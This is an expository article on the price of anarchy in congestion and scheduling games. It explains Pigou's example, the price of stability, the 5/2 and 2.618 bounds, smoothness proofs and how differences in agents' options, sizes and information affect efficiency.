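# The price of anarchy among unequal autonomous agents sharing resources

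## What the price of anarchy measures

The price of anarchy is a ratio from game theory that compares two results for a shared system. The first is what the group gets when every user chooses for itself and the choices settle into a stable pattern. The second is the best the group could get if a planner assigned the choices. Two computer scientists introduced the ratio in 1999 with internet traffic in mind, and researchers have since applied it to roads, servers, sensor networks and teams of robots. Designers can use it to measure how much a group may lose if its programs or vehicles decide for themselves, without central control.

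Most of the theory concerns congestion games. An agent, or player, is a decision-maker that chooses for its own benefit: a program, a robot, a vehicle or a person. A resource is anything that several agents can use at once and that can become crowded, such as a road, a server or a communication channel. In a congestion game each agent picks a set of resources from the sets open to it, and the cost of a resource depends on how much the agents use it. Hill, Collins and Brown (2026), in *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games*, give the usual notation. If x agents use resource e, each of them bears a cost ℓₑ(x), and an agent's own cost is the sum over the resources it has picked. Adding up over all agents gives the social cost:

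social cost = sum over all resources e of x · ℓₑ(x)

On a road network this is the total time that everyone spends travelling.

A set of choices is a Nash equilibrium if no agent can gain by changing only its own choice. It is still an equilibrium if two agents could both gain by changing their choices together, or if the whole group would prefer another outcome.

### Pigou's two roads

The standard example goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou in 1920. Suppose 1,000 drivers want to get from A to B. A wide road always takes 1 minute. A narrow road takes x/1000 minutes when x drivers use it. The narrow road never takes more than a minute, so no driver has a reason to prefer the wide one. All 1,000 take the narrow road, each trip takes a minute, and the total travel time is 1,000 minutes.

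If a planner sends x drivers down the narrow road and the rest down the wide one, their total travel time is x²/1000 + (1000 − x) minutes. This is lowest at x = 500, when drivers on the narrow road spend a total of 250 minutes and those on the wide road spend 500, making 750 altogether. The price of anarchy is 1000/750, or 4/3.

No driver's trip takes longer under the planner's split. The 500 drivers on the wide road still take a minute, and the other 500 take half a minute. But the split is unstable, because any driver on the wide road could switch to the narrow one and arrive in 0.501 minutes. Others would follow until the narrow road was about as slow as the wide one.

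The inefficiency arises because the switching driver ignores the delay it causes others. Its own trip takes 0.501 minutes, but it also slows each of the 500 drivers already on the narrow road by a thousandth of a minute, or half a minute in total. The trip therefore adds 1.001 minutes to the group's total travel time, compared with 1 minute if the driver had stayed on the wide road. *How Bad is Selfish Routing?* (Roughgarden and Tardos, 2001) gives the general form. A little extra traffic on a road with delay ℓ(x) raises the total time, per unit of traffic added, by ℓ(x) + x · ℓ′(x), where ℓ′ is the rate at which the delay grows. The first term is the newcomer's own delay, and the second is the extra delay for everyone else on that road. Drivers face only the first term. If they faced both, their selfish choices would produce the optimum, provided that x · ℓ(x) is convex, as it is in all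 the examples here.

The price of anarchy depends on how steeply the delay rises. If the narrow road instead takes (x/1000)¹⁰ minutes, all the drivers still crowd onto it and spend 1,000 minutes in total. A planner who diverts only about 213 of them reduces the total to roughly 285 minutes, so the ratio is about 3.5. Roughgarden and Tardos point out that the ratio grows without limit as the power increases. Any bound on the price of anarchy therefore applies only to a particular class of cost functions. The most studied class is affine costs, which grow in a straight line with use and have the form ax + b, with a and b not negative.

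### One ratio for costs, another for welfare

When agents bear costs, the definition is

price of anarchy = social cost of the worst equilibrium ÷ lowest possible social cost

and the result is at least 1. Many models have agents produce something of value instead, and then the measure is welfare, normally the sum of all agents' benefits:

price of anarchy = welfare of the worst equilibrium ÷ highest possible welfare

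The welfare form of the price of anarchy is at most 1. *Deriving the Pure Price of Anarchy for Networked Resource Allocation Games* (Singh and Brown, 2026) uses this form for agents such as robots and sensors, and defines welfare as the total value of the resources that the group covers. For example, suppose two robots can each inspect one of two sites, site A worth 10 and site B worth 9, and a second visit to the same site adds nothing. If neither robot can tell what the other is doing and each goes to the more valuable site, both go to A. The group gets 10 out of a possible 19, a ratio of about 0.53.

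An improvement lowers a cost ratio but raises a welfare ratio, so results are easy to misread. A cost ratio of 2 means that the group's cost is twice what it needs to be, and a welfare ratio of 1/2 means that the group gets half the welfare it could. In both forms, a ratio of 1 is optimal. *The Price of Anarchy for Transportation Networks with Mixed Autonomy* (Lazar, Coogan and Pedarsani, 2017) at one point describes the ratio with the optimal delay in the numerator, though its figures of 4/3 and above make sense only with the optimal delay in the denominator. For a class of games, researchers report the ratio for the worst game, which is the highest cost ratio or the lowest welfare ratio.

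A game can have several equilibria, some much better than others. The price of stability makes the same comparison as the price of anarchy, but with the best equilibrium instead of the worst. *The Price of Stability for Network Design with Fair Cost Allocation* (Anshelevich, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2004) introduced the name, and its simplest example shows how much the two measures can differ. Suppose k agents each need a connection between the same two points. One link costs 1, another costs k, and the users of a link split its cost equally. If all the agents use the expensive link, each pays 1. An agent that moved alone to the cheap link would also pay 1, so none has a reason to move, even though together they pay k times the optimal total. All of them using the cheap link is also an equilibrium, and it is optimal. The price of anarchy is therefore k, and the price of stability is 1.

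Even the best equilibrium can fall short of the optimum. In a second example from Anshelevich and colleagues, k agents can share a link that costs slightly more than 1, and agent number i also has a private link that costs 1/i. The group's total cost is lowest when everyone shares, but agent k would then pay slightly more than 1/k, so it switches to its private link. The remaining k − 1 agents now pay slightly more than 1/(k − 1) each, so the next one leaves, and so on until none remain. The only equilibrium costs 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k, which is about 2.9 for ten agents.

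A run of selfish moves always ends if there are finitely many agents and each has the same effect on a resource. Whenever an agent moves, a quantity called the potential falls by exactly what that agent saves. There are only finitely many outcomes, so the potential must eventually stop falling, and the outcome where it stops is a Nash equilibrium. Games of this kind therefore always have an equilibrium in which no agent randomises.

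A designer should choose between the two measures based on how much they can influence the agents' starting point. Anshelevich and colleagues had in mind a network protocol that proposes a solution, which each user can accept or abandon. Such a protocol can aim for the best equilibrium. If nothing coordinates the agents in this way, the worst equilibrium is the safer guide.

### A few agents or a continuum

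An atomic game has finitely many agents, each of which can affect the outcome, while a nonatomic game has a continuum of agents, each too small to affect it. A continuum approximates rush-hour traffic or packets on a large network reasonably well, but six robots sharing two lifts form an atomic game. Correa, Schulz and Stier-Moses trace congestion games to Robert Rosenthal and nonatomic games to David Schmeidler, both in 1973. They trace the best-known nonatomic example, a model of road traffic, to John Wardrop in 1952.

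In a two-driver version of Pigou's example, the wide road always takes one minute and the narrow road takes x/2 minutes when x drivers use it. Both drivers taking the narrow road is an equilibrium, with a total of 2 minutes. One driver on each road is also an equilibrium, since the driver on the wide road would need a full minute either way, and its total of 1.5 minutes is optimal. So the price of anarchy is 4/3 and the price of stability is 1. With 1,000 drivers there is again a second equilibrium, in which one driver stays on the wide road, but its total is 999.001 minutes, barely less than the 1,000 minutes when everyone takes the narrow road. In the continuum the two prices are equal, because all equilibria of a nonatomic routing game have the same total delay, as Roughgarden and Tardos show, following work from the 1950s. They also prove that with affine costs the ratio in these games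 never exceeds 4/3 on any network, a bound that two parallel roads already reach. For atomic games with affine costs, the corresponding bound is 5/2.

### Jobs choosing machines

Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou (1999) introduced the measure in *Worst-case Equilibria* to study how much performance the internet loses because no authority regulates its users. Computer scientists already had ratios for two other handicaps, limited computing power and missing information, and Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou wanted one for lack of coordination. They compared the optimum with the worst equilibrium, whereas earlier studies had used the best.

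Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou modelled a scheduling problem. Each agent has a job of a certain length and picks one of several parallel links, or equivalently machines. A job is finished when everything on its machine is finished. Agents may choose at random, and the social cost is the expected load of the busiest machine, rather than a sum as in Pigou's example. Suppose there are two jobs of length 1 and two identical machines, and each agent tosses a fair coin to choose. Both machines offer the same expected finishing time, so neither agent can do better by favouring one, and this is an equilibrium. Half the time both jobs land on the same machine, giving it a load of 2; otherwise each machine has a load of 1. The expected load of the busiest machine is therefore 1.5, while the optimum is 1. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou proved that 3/2 is the worst possible ratio for two equal machines,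 for any number of jobs of any length. If the two machines differ in speed, the ratio can reach the golden ratio, about 1.618.

Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou called their measure the "coordination ratio". Roughgarden and Tardos credit Papadimitriou with the name "price of anarchy", which appears in the abstract of the republished paper, *Worst-case equilibria* (Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou, 2009).

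In this model the machines are resources, but in others they are the agents. In *The Anarchy of Scheduling Without Money* (2016), Giannakopoulos, Koutsoupias and Kyropoulou study machines that each privately know how long they need for a task and may report a false time to the scheduler to avoid work. *A proof of the Nisan-Ronen conjecture* (2023) also assumes that selfish agents with private processing times control the machines. A cloud service fits either description, depending on whether customers' jobs choose servers or server owners compete over jobs, and a bound for one situation does not carry over to the other.

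### Five ways agents can differ

Pigou's drivers are all alike, yet they waste a quarter of their travel time. The loss can therefore arise without inequality between agents, though inequality can change its size considerably. In a symmetric game, all agents have the same options and the same costs for the same choices. All other games are called asymmetric, but this term is too broad on its own because agents can differ in at least five respects.

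Agents can differ in which resources they are able to use. *Price of Anarchy of Multi-Stage Machine Scheduling Games* (Chen and Huang, 2025) lists problems in which each job can run only on certain machines as a standard type of scheduling problem. For example, a program that needs a graphics processor can run only on the few servers that have one, while a program that sorts text can run on any server.

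The jobs in Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou's model do differ in length, so a job that occupies a server for ten hours can compete with one that needs ten seconds.

Agents of equal size can still differ in their effect on others. Lazar and colleagues consider self-driving cars that follow the vehicle in front closely, in platoons. Cars outside a platoon need a gap about 2.5 times as long. Both types suffer the same delay on a given stretch of road, but an ordinary car causes more of it. They show that the 4/3 limit for affine costs then no longer holds, and that the ratio can become arbitrarily large when the two types differ enough.

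Agents can also differ in their goals. Two delivery robots may take up the same space and have the same corridors open to them, but if one is instructed to arrive early and the other to save its battery, they will rank the routes differently. A robot designed to count part of the delay it causes others would rank them in yet another way.

Finally, agents can differ in their information. Singh and Brown let each agent observe only some of the others, as happens when a radio link fails or an adversary jams it. In the example of the two inspection sites, suppose that one robot can now see the other heading for site A, and that its designer has told it to maximise its marginal contribution, which is the change in total welfare from its taking part. Its contribution would be 0 at A and 9 at B, so it goes to B and the group collects all 19. Private knowledge, like that of the machines that misreport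 their speed, is also a difference in information.

Real agents often differ in several of these respects at once. A self-driving taxi may affect traffic differently from a private car, have more information about road conditions, and be designed to maximize its operator's revenue rather than minimize its passenger's travel time.

### Proofs, experiments and measurements

A proof covers every game in a class, including games nobody has built yet. Roughgarden and Tardos's 4/3 limit shows how this is possible. It applies to any network where the travel time on each road is an affine function of its traffic. Halving the traffic on every route at equilibrium gives the optimal way to route half the traffic, and the total travel time is then at least a quarter of the equilibrium total. Adding the other half back, by any routes, adds at least half of the equilibrium total. The optimal total is therefore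 at least three quarters of the equilibrium total, which gives the 4/3 limit. In Pigou's example, the two parts are 250 and 500 minutes. The argument doesn't depend on the network's layout or the number of destinations.

When a class is too complicated for this sort of argument, researchers use a computer to search for the worst case by solving an optimisation problem. A bound found this way is only as general as the class used in the calculation, which often has a fixed number of agents.

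Worst-case results set a limit that a typical system may be nowhere near. Hill and colleagues give a more specific reason for caution by proving that in any atomic congestion game that attains the worst-case ratio, every agent is indifferent between its equilibrium choice and its choice in the optimum. Pigou's drivers are also indifferent, since a driver who moves to the wide road when everyone is on the narrow one loses nothing. A small inducement could therefore break an equilibrium this bad.

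Proofs also assume that the agents reach an equilibrium, but whether real software does so has to be tested by experiment. Yao, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, had agents built on large language models repeatedly compete for shares of a single resource at a price that rises with total demand. Selfish play in this game provably keeps at least 3/4 of the best possible welfare. The researchers tested whether the models would play selfishly or find some way to coordinate. The results of such an experiment apply to the models, instructions and number of rounds tested. No theorem rules out different behavior from a newer model or from the same model given differently worded instructions.

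Measuring a working system avoids the question of whether the agents are realistic, but engineers can record only how long trips or jobs actually take. They have to estimate the optimum, which never happened, from a model of how delay responds to use. Even with perfect data, the optimum can be hard to calculate. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou note that finding the best assignment of jobs to machines is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast on every large case. Errors in the estimate change the measured price of anarchy. If Pigou's drivers spend 1,000 minutes and an analyst puts the optimum at 900 instead of 750, the ratio drops from 1.33 to 1.11, and the analyst misses 150 of the 250 minutes of avoidable delay.

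## Proofs for agents with different options

When a finite number of agents share resources with affine costs, selfish choices can raise the group's total cost to as much as 5/2 times the optimum. Christodoulou and Koutsoupias (2005), in *The Price of Anarchy of Finite Congestion Games*, and Awerbuch, Azar and Epstein (2005), in *The Price of Routing Unsplittable Flow*, proved this independently and presented it at the same conference. The bound holds for any number of agents and resources, and the agents can have different options, so one may have fifty routes and another only one. It assumes that each agent adds exactly one user to every resource it picks. For agents of different sizes, the bound rises to about 2.618.

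### Why the ratio cannot exceed 5/2

The proof compares an equilibrium with the optimum, resource by resource. Suppose z agents use a resource at the equilibrium and y agents use it in the optimum. Both numbers can vary between resources, as can the constants a and b in the cost.

Take any agent at the equilibrium and imagine that it alone switches to the option it has in the optimum. Each resource in that option would then have at most z + 1 users: the z agents already there, plus the newcomer. At an equilibrium no such switch pays, so

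agent's equilibrium cost ≤ sum of a(z + 1) + b over the resources in its optimal option

Every agent has an inequality of this kind. Adding them up puts the social cost of the equilibrium on the left. On the right, each resource appears once for each of the y agents that use it in the optimum:

equilibrium cost ≤ sum over all resources of y · [a(z + 1) + b]

The right-hand side still mixes the two outcomes. Christodoulou and Koutsoupias separate them with a fact about whole numbers:

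y(z + 1) ≤ (5/3)y² + (1/3)z²

For y = 0 this is obvious. For y = 1 it reduces to (z − 1)(z − 2) ≥ 0, which is true because no whole number lies strictly between 1 and 2. For y = 2 or more it holds for every z, whole or not. A resource contributes y(ay + b) to the optimal cost and z(az + b) to the equilibrium cost. Applying the inequality to every resource therefore gives

equilibrium cost ≤ (5/3) · optimal cost + (1/3) · equilibrium cost

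The inequality still holds with the constant b, since b·y is at most (5/3)b·y. Subtracting a third of the equilibrium cost from both sides shows that two thirds of the equilibrium cost is at most five thirds of the optimal cost, so the equilibrium cost is at most 5/2 times the optimal cost.

The same steps give a limit of only 4/3 for a continuum of agents. A negligibly small agent adds nothing to the load when it switches, so the + 1 disappears. Since (y − z/2)² is never negative, yz is at most y² + z²/4, and the final inequality has 1 and 1/4 in place of 5/3 and 1/3. The limit is then 1/(1 − 1/4), or 4/3. The difference between 4/3 and 5/2 comes entirely from the + 1. An agent in a small group has to account for the load it would add to any resource it might move to, and this can keep it in a bad choice that a negligible agent would abandon.

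### Smoothness

Roughgarden (2015), in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*, turned this kind of proof into a general method. Take any two outcomes of a game, s and s*, and for each agent work out what it would pay if it alone switched from its choice in s to its choice in s*. Roughgarden calls the game (λ, μ)-smooth if, for every such pair of outcomes,

sum of the agents' costs after these single switches ≤ λ · cost of s* + μ · cost of s

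In a (λ, μ)-smooth game with μ below 1, the total cost of any equilibrium is at most λ/(1 − μ) times the optimum. Congestion games with affine costs are (5/3, 1/3)-smooth, so the bound for them is 5/2.

The proof uses the equilibrium assumption only to establish that no agent gains by switching to its option in the optimum. The other steps hold for any outcome. If agents choose at random or vary their choices from round to round, averaging the inequalities therefore still shows that the average social cost is at most 5/2 times the optimum, provided that no agent would have had a lower average cost by always taking its option in the optimum. This covers equilibria in which agents randomise independently, as well as correlated equilibria, in which a mediator privately recommends a choice to each agent and none can gain by disobeying.

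Christodoulou and Koutsoupias at first obtained a weaker limit of 2.618 for randomised equilibria. They had applied the inequality to the expected number of users, which need not be a whole number, and the inequality fails for y = 1 and z = 1.5. Their follow-up paper, *On the price of anarchy and stability of correlated equilibria* (2005), applied it separately to each possible outcome. The number of users is then always whole, so the limit is 5/2 again.

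For welfare, the inequality is reversed: the agents' benefits after the single switches must total at least λ times the welfare of s* minus μ times the welfare of s. Every equilibrium then has at least λ/(1 + μ) of the best possible welfare. Roughgarden's example is a class of games in which agents choose locations to cover. Covering more never lowers welfare, but each addition is worth less when the group already covers more. Each agent's payoff is at least the welfare that agent adds, and the payoffs together do not exceed total welfare. These games are therefore (1, 1)-smooth, so every equilibrium has at least half of the best possible welfare.

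### A three-agent game that reaches the bound

Christodoulou and Koutsoupias also found games in which the ratio is exactly 5/2. The smallest has three agents and six resources, and each resource costs every user an amount equal to its number of users. Each agent can take either a pair of resources or a triple:

| Agent | Pair | Triple |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | g1, h1 | g2, h2, h3 |
| 2 | g2, h2 | g3, h3, h1 |
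| 3 | g3, h3 | g1, h1, h2 |

If all three agents take their pairs, every resource has one user. Each agent then has a cost of 2, and the total is 6. No outcome has a lower total, because every option contains at least two resources.

If all three agents take their triples, each g resource has one user and each h resource has two. Each agent's cost is 1 + 2 + 2 = 5, and the total is 15. If agent 1 switched to its pair, its cost would be 2 on g1, which agent 3 already uses, and 3 on h1, which agents 2 and 3 already use. Its total would still be 5, so it gains nothing by switching. The same is true of the other two agents, so the outcome is an equilibrium. The price of anarchy is 15/6, or 5/2.

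The loads in this game are chosen to make the inequality in the upper-bound proof an equality, which is how Bhawalkar, Gairing and Roughgarden build worst cases in *Weighted Congestion Games*. Equality holds when one agent uses a resource in the optimum and either one or two use it at the equilibrium, as on the g and h resources.

Awerbuch and colleagues reach 5/2 with a small network of three junctions, U, V and W, with a one-way road in each direction between every two of them. The roads from V to U and from W to U cause no delay, and each of the other four delays every user by the number of agents on it. One agent travels from U to V, one from U to W, one from V to W and one from W to V. If all of them drive directly, each has a delay of 1 and the total is 4. Another equilibrium is for every agent to detour through the remaining junction. The two agents that start at U then have a delay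 of 3 each and the other two have a delay of 2 each, for a total of 10. No agent would reduce its delay by switching to its direct road, because other agents' detours use that road.

The bound of 5/2 does not show how common the games that reach it are, but the proof shows how restricted they are. For the ratio to be exactly 5/2, every resource that has users and a nonzero cost must have exactly one user in the optimum, at most two at the equilibrium, and no fixed cost b. A busy road has far more users than this. If at least 100 agents use each resource that the optimum uses, the + 1 has little effect, and the same steps give a limit of about 1.35.

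Even in the three-agent game, the agents might never reach the bad equilibrium. The game has eight possible outcomes, and the only equilibria are the one with all pairs and the one with all triples. From each of the other six, moves that strictly benefit the mover always end with all pairs. That equilibrium is optimal, so the game's price of stability is 1.

Across all congestion games with affine costs, the price of stability is higher, at 1 + 1/√3, or about 1.577. Christodoulou and Koutsoupias constructed games that approach this value and proved an upper limit of 1.6. Their proof uses the potential, a quantity that falls with every selfish move. If the agents start at the optimum and move selfishly, they end at an equilibrium whose potential is no higher than the optimum's. Adding this inequality to the equilibrium inequality gives the limit of 1.6. *Tight Bounds for Selfish and Greedy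 Load Balancing* (Caragiannis, Flammini and colleagues, 2006) lowered the limit to 1 + 1/√3 by giving the two inequalities different weights.

### Giving every agent the same options

In the three-agent game, opening all six options to everyone would eliminate the loss. Agent 1's triple, {g2, h2, h3}, contains agent 2's pair, {g2, h2}. If agent 1 could take that pair, it would drop h3 and reduce its cost from 5 to 3. Every triple contains some agent's pair, so no agent would choose a triple. Two agents on the same pair would each have a cost of 4, and either could reduce its cost to 2 by moving to a free pair. The agents would therefore end up on three different pairs, which is optimal.

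Other games have equilibria far from optimal even though all agents have the same options. In a two-agent version of a construction by Christodoulou and Koutsoupias, ten resources stand in two rows of five, and the cost of using a resource equals its number of users. Either agent can take the whole upper row, the whole lower row, the left part of both rows (positions 1, 2 and 3) or the right part of both rows (positions 3, 4 and 5). If each agent takes a different row, each has a cost of 5, which is optimal. If one agent takes the left parts and the other the right parts, they share only position 3 in each row, so each has a cost of 1 + 1 + 2 per row, or 8 in total. If the agent on the left parts switched to either full row, its cost would be 1 + 1 + 2 + 2 + 2, which is still 8. If it switched to the right parts, its cost would be 12. The same holds for the other agent by symmetry, so this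 outcome is an equilibrium, and its cost is 8/5 times the optimum.

For n agents with common options, Christodoulou and Koutsoupias proved that the price of anarchy is at most (5n − 2)/(2n + 1), and that some games reach this value. The worst-case ratios for total cost are then:

| Number of agents | Same options for all | Options can differ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.60 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 1.86 | 2.50 |
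| 10 | 2.29 | 2.50 |
| 100 | 2.48 | 2.50 |

The bound is lower when all agents have the same options, because an agent can switch to any of the n options used in the optimum and the proof can average over these switches. Some switches are to options that include resources the agent already uses, and on those resources the switch adds no extra user. With more agents, this happens on a smaller share of the resources. The bound is below 5/2 by 9/(4n + 2), which is 0.64 for three agents and 0.02 for a hundred.

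Christodoulou and Koutsoupias left open whether a road network could be this bad if all agents had the same origin and destination. More than a decade later, Correa, de Jong and colleagues showed that it can, in *The Inefficiency of Nash and Subgame Perfect Equilibria for Network Routing*. Their network for three agents has three parallel routes of five roads each. The first and last road of a route each cost an agent 2 for every agent using that road, and the three in the middle each cost 1 for every agent. Connecting roads with zero cost lead from one route to another. If each agent stays on its own route, it has a total cost of 7. At the bad equilibrium, the agents zigzag between the routes, so that two of them share every second road, and each has a total cost of 13. The ratio is 13/7, the value the formula gives for three agents.

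Having agents choose in turn does not reliably lower the price of anarchy. Correa and colleagues studied agents that see all earlier choices and correctly anticipate later ones. On networks with a common origin and destination, choosing in turn lowers the worst case for two agents from 8/5 to 7/5. But with n agents, the ratio can grow in proportion to √n, far beyond the smoothness bound of 5/2. That bound does not apply because the outcome need not be an equilibrium of the game in which all agents choose at once.

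Bhawalkar and colleagues extended the comparison beyond affine costs. They proved that for any class of cost functions, games with common options come arbitrarily close to the worst case for games with different options as the number of agents and resources grows. Opening every option to everyone therefore does not by itself improve the worst-case guarantee on total cost when there are many agents, although it can still remove the loss in a particular system, as it does in the three-agent game.

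### When each agent needs only one resource

Equal access does improve the guarantee when each agent picks a single resource, such as a server for its job. The two-driver version of Pigou's example has a price of anarchy of 4/3, but it also has an optimal equilibrium. Caragiannis and colleagues give a similar example with two servers in which the bad outcome is the only equilibrium. Each user's cost is the number of users on the first server, or slightly more than twice the number of users on the second. Both agents choose the first server, for a total cost of 4, although using one server each would reduce the total to about 3. *The Impact of Selfish Behavior in Load Balancing Games* (Bilò and Vinci, 2022) lists 4/3 as the exact limit for any number of agents and servers with affine costs.

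This limit follows from a short argument. Let L be the highest cost that any agent incurs at the equilibrium. One more user would bring the cost of any server to at least L, because otherwise an agent with cost L would move there. When the agents are rearranged into the optimum, those who move go from a cost of at most L to a cost of at least L, so they save nothing. Only agents who stay on a server that others leave can save. If the number of users drops from z to y, the y agents who stay save ay(z − y) between them. This is at most az²/4, a quarter of the total cost to the server's users at the equilibrium. The total cost at the optimum is therefore at least three quarters of the total cost at the equilibrium.

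The argument fails if an agent whose cost is L cannot use the lower-cost server. Caragiannis and colleagues proved that the limit then returns to 5/2. In their construction the servers form a branching tree, and each agent can use only the two servers at the ends of one branch. The cost per user falls by a third at each level away from the root. At the equilibrium every agent uses the server nearer the root. The root server, for instance, has two users, each with a cost of 2. Each server one level down also has two users, and a third would raise the cost there to 3 × 2/3 = 2. No agent therefore gains by moving alone, although almost all of them would have a server to themselves if they all moved one level outwards. With a chain of servers of ever lower cost attached to each outermost branch, the ratio approaches 5/2 as the tree grows.

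Every agent in the tree has the same number of options, exactly two servers. The harm comes from options that overlap only in part, with each agent's alternative server full of agents whose own alternatives are also full.

Making the servers identical lowers the limit on the price of anarchy somewhat. Caragiannis and colleagues proved that the limit is about 2.012 if the servers have the same affine cost function but agents can use only some of them. Bilò and Vinci conclude that if the servers can differ, restricting each agent to a single resource improves the guarantee only when the agents also have equal size and the same options.

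The value also rises if agents need several resources at once. Bilò and Vinci report that when every agent picks any k resources from a common pool, the limit is between about 1.34 and 28/13 (about 2.15). In road networks, the limit depends on the layout. According to *Price of Anarchy in Paving Matroid Congestion Games* (2023), Fotakis extended the 4/3 limit to extension-parallel networks, in which each route has a road that no other route uses. Hao and Michini (2023), in *Inefficiency of pure Nash equilibria in network congestion games*, point out that smoothness cannot produce such improved bounds. Smoothness proofs use only one alternative for each agent, its option in the optimum, whereas the argument for 4/3 above relies on agents being able to move to any server.

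All these figures assume that agents can keep moving until none wants to. But many jobs arrive one at a time and have to stay on the server they first choose. If each new job picks whichever server is best for it at that moment, the final total can be up to 2 + √5, or about 4.24, times the optimum. This limit was already known for congestion games in general, and Bilò and Vinci showed that it is no lower when each job needs only one server and jobs differ in which servers they can use.

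### The worst-off agent

Total cost rises by the same amount whether one agent takes 90 minutes longer or 90 agents each take one minute longer. Christodoulou and Koutsoupias therefore also measured outcomes by the cost of the worst-off agent. On this measure, the price of anarchy is the highest individual cost at the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest that a planner could make it.

When all agents have the same options, this ratio is still at most 5/2. The worst-off agent could switch to the option that any of the n agents uses in the optimum, so its cost is at most the average cost of those switches. The proof for total cost already bounds that average. When agents have different options, the ratio can grow in proportion to √n.

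With 91 agents, their example uses a road with ten stages. One agent has to travel through all ten, and each stage also has nine local agents that travel through that stage only. Every stage has one short link, where each user's cost equals the number of agents on the link, and nine long links, where each user's cost is ten times the number of agents on that link. A planner can give each local agent its own long link and leave the short links to the through agent. Every agent's total cost is then 10.

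At the worst equilibrium, all agents use the short links. Each short link has ten users and a cost of 10, so each local agent still incurs a cost of 10, but the through agent now incurs 10 at every stage, or 100 in total. No agent would gain by switching, because an empty long link also has a cost of 10. By this measure, the price of anarchy is 10.

The total cost is 1,000, compared with 910 under the planner's assignment, and the through agent bears the whole increase. The lowest possible total is 750, which a planner could reach by having four local agents share the short link with the through agent at each stage. The through agent's cost would then be 50. The price of anarchy of this game is therefore only 4/3 for total cost. A software request that passes through ten shared services, each with its own regular users, could be in the through agent's position, and an operator who monitored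 only the average delay would see little wrong.

There may be no better equilibrium to steer the agents towards. In their follow-up paper, Christodoulou and Koutsoupias note that a tiny change to the costs makes the bad choices the best ones whatever the other agents do. If a long link costs slightly more than 10 for a single user, the short link always has the lower cost, and in the only equilibrium the through agent's cost is about ten times what it has to be. The price of stability, measured by the worst-off agent's cost, is therefore also of order √n. A protocol that proposed the planner's assignment would fail because every local agent would leave its long link.

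## Proofs for agents of different size or effect

In a weighted congestion game each agent has a size, and the load on a resource is the total size of the agents using it. A large agent may be a long job, a big internet provider or, as Bhawalkar and colleagues point out, a group of identical users who act as one. The social cost weights each agent's delay by its size, so an agent of size 3 with a delay of 2 minutes contributes 6. The limit on the price of anarchy for affine costs is 1 + φ, or about 2.618, where φ is the golden ratio.

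The proof differs from that of the 5/2 limit in one place. Let z be the load on a resource at the equilibrium and y its load in the optimum. An agent of size w that switches to the resource raises the load to at most z + w, and w is at most y, because the agent is itself part of the optimal load. For costs of the form ax, adding up the agents' inequalities in proportion to their sizes gives

equilibrium cost ≤ sum over all resources of a · y(z + y)

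For any m between 0 and 1, yz is at most m·z² + y²/(4m), so the equilibrium cost is at most (1 + 1/(4m)) times the optimal cost, plus m times the equilibrium cost. The ratio of equilibrium cost to optimal cost is therefore at most (1 + 1/(4m))/(1 − m), which has a minimum of about 2.618 at m ≈ 0.309. Adding a fixed cost b does not raise this bound.

The inequality becomes an equality when z is 1.618 times y. Agents of equal size cannot produce that ratio when the optimum places one agent on the resource, because the equilibrium load is then a whole number. Agents of unequal size can produce it, which is why the price of anarchy rises from 2.5 to 2.618.

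### Parallel links reach the worst case

For costs that are polynomials of degree at most d with no negative coefficients, the limit is

φ_d^(d+1), where φ_d is the positive number with (φ_d + 1)^d = φ_d^(d+1)

Bhawalkar and colleagues credit this formula to earlier work by Aland and others. They then proved that a set of parallel links, all open to every agent, already reaches it. With equal sizes, such simple networks have much lower limits than congestion games in general:

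| Degree d | Equal sizes, parallel links | Equal sizes, any game | Unequal sizes, parallel links or any game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.33 | 2.50 | 2.62 |
| 2 | 1.63 | 9.58 | 9.91 |
| 3 | 1.90 | 41.5 | 47.8 |
| 4 | 2.15 | 268 | 277 |

When games can have any structure, unequal sizes raise the limit by at most 15 per cent in these four cases, but on parallel links with costs of degree 4, they raise it from about 2 to 277.

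For affine costs, the construction arranges servers in levels. A level might have seven times as many servers as the one above, with each server about 2.7 times as slow and the jobs meant for that level about 4.3 times smaller. In the optimum, every job has a server on its own level to itself. At the bad equilibrium, every job is one level above its own, with seven jobs to a server. A job that moved down to its own level would find a slower server already holding smaller jobs, and its delay would be the same. The servers on the lowest level are empty but slower still. As the number of levels grows, the ratio approaches 2.618. Every server is open to every job, but a large job would take so long on the slow servers that most of them are useless to it, much as if it had no right to use them.

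Most of the inefficiency disappears when servers are identical. Suppose three servers each have a cost equal to their load, and there are two jobs of size 3 and six of size 1. If the two large jobs share a server and the small ones are split evenly between the other two, the loads are 6, 3 and 3. A large job would still face a load of 6 if it moved, so this is an equilibrium, with a social cost of 36 + 9 + 9 = 54. A load of 4 on each server would give a social cost of 48. The ratio is 9/8, which Bilò and Vinci list as the upper limit for identical servers with affine costs when every job can use any server. If the servers differ and each job must stay on the one it chose on arrival, unequal job sizes raise the limit from about 4.24 to about 7.46.

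### A game that never settles

With unequal sizes, a game may have no equilibrium unless agents randomise. Christodoulou, Gairing and colleagues (2020), in *Existence and Complexity of Approximate Equilibria in Weighted Congestion Games*, describe a family of such games, and the smallest has two agents. Rescaled to whole numbers, it has a heavy agent of size 2 and a light agent of size 1. There are two servers, each with a cost of 40 times its load, and two links, each with a cost of 9 times the square of its load. The heavy agent takes server 1 with link 1, or server 2 with link 2. The light agent takes server 1 with link 2, or server 2 with link 1. The two therefore always share either a server or a link, never both:

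| Shared resource | Heavy agent's delay | Light agent's delay |
|---|---|---|
| A server | 120 + 36 = 156 | 120 + 9 = 129 |
| A link | 80 + 81 = 161 | 40 + 81 = 121 |

Whenever either agent switches, the two go from sharing a server to sharing a link, or the reverse. The heavy agent is better off when they share a server and the light agent is better off when they share a link, so one of them can always gain by switching.

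Harks and Klimm (2012), in *On the Existence of Pure Nash Equilibria in Weighted Congestion Games*, showed that with three or more agents, the only continuous cost functions that guarantee an equilibrium without randomising are affine functions and certain exponential ones. For other cost functions, deciding whether a given game has such an equilibrium can be NP-hard, according to Christodoulou and colleagues. The price-of-anarchy limits still hold, because they also cover equilibria in which agents randomise, and these always exist.

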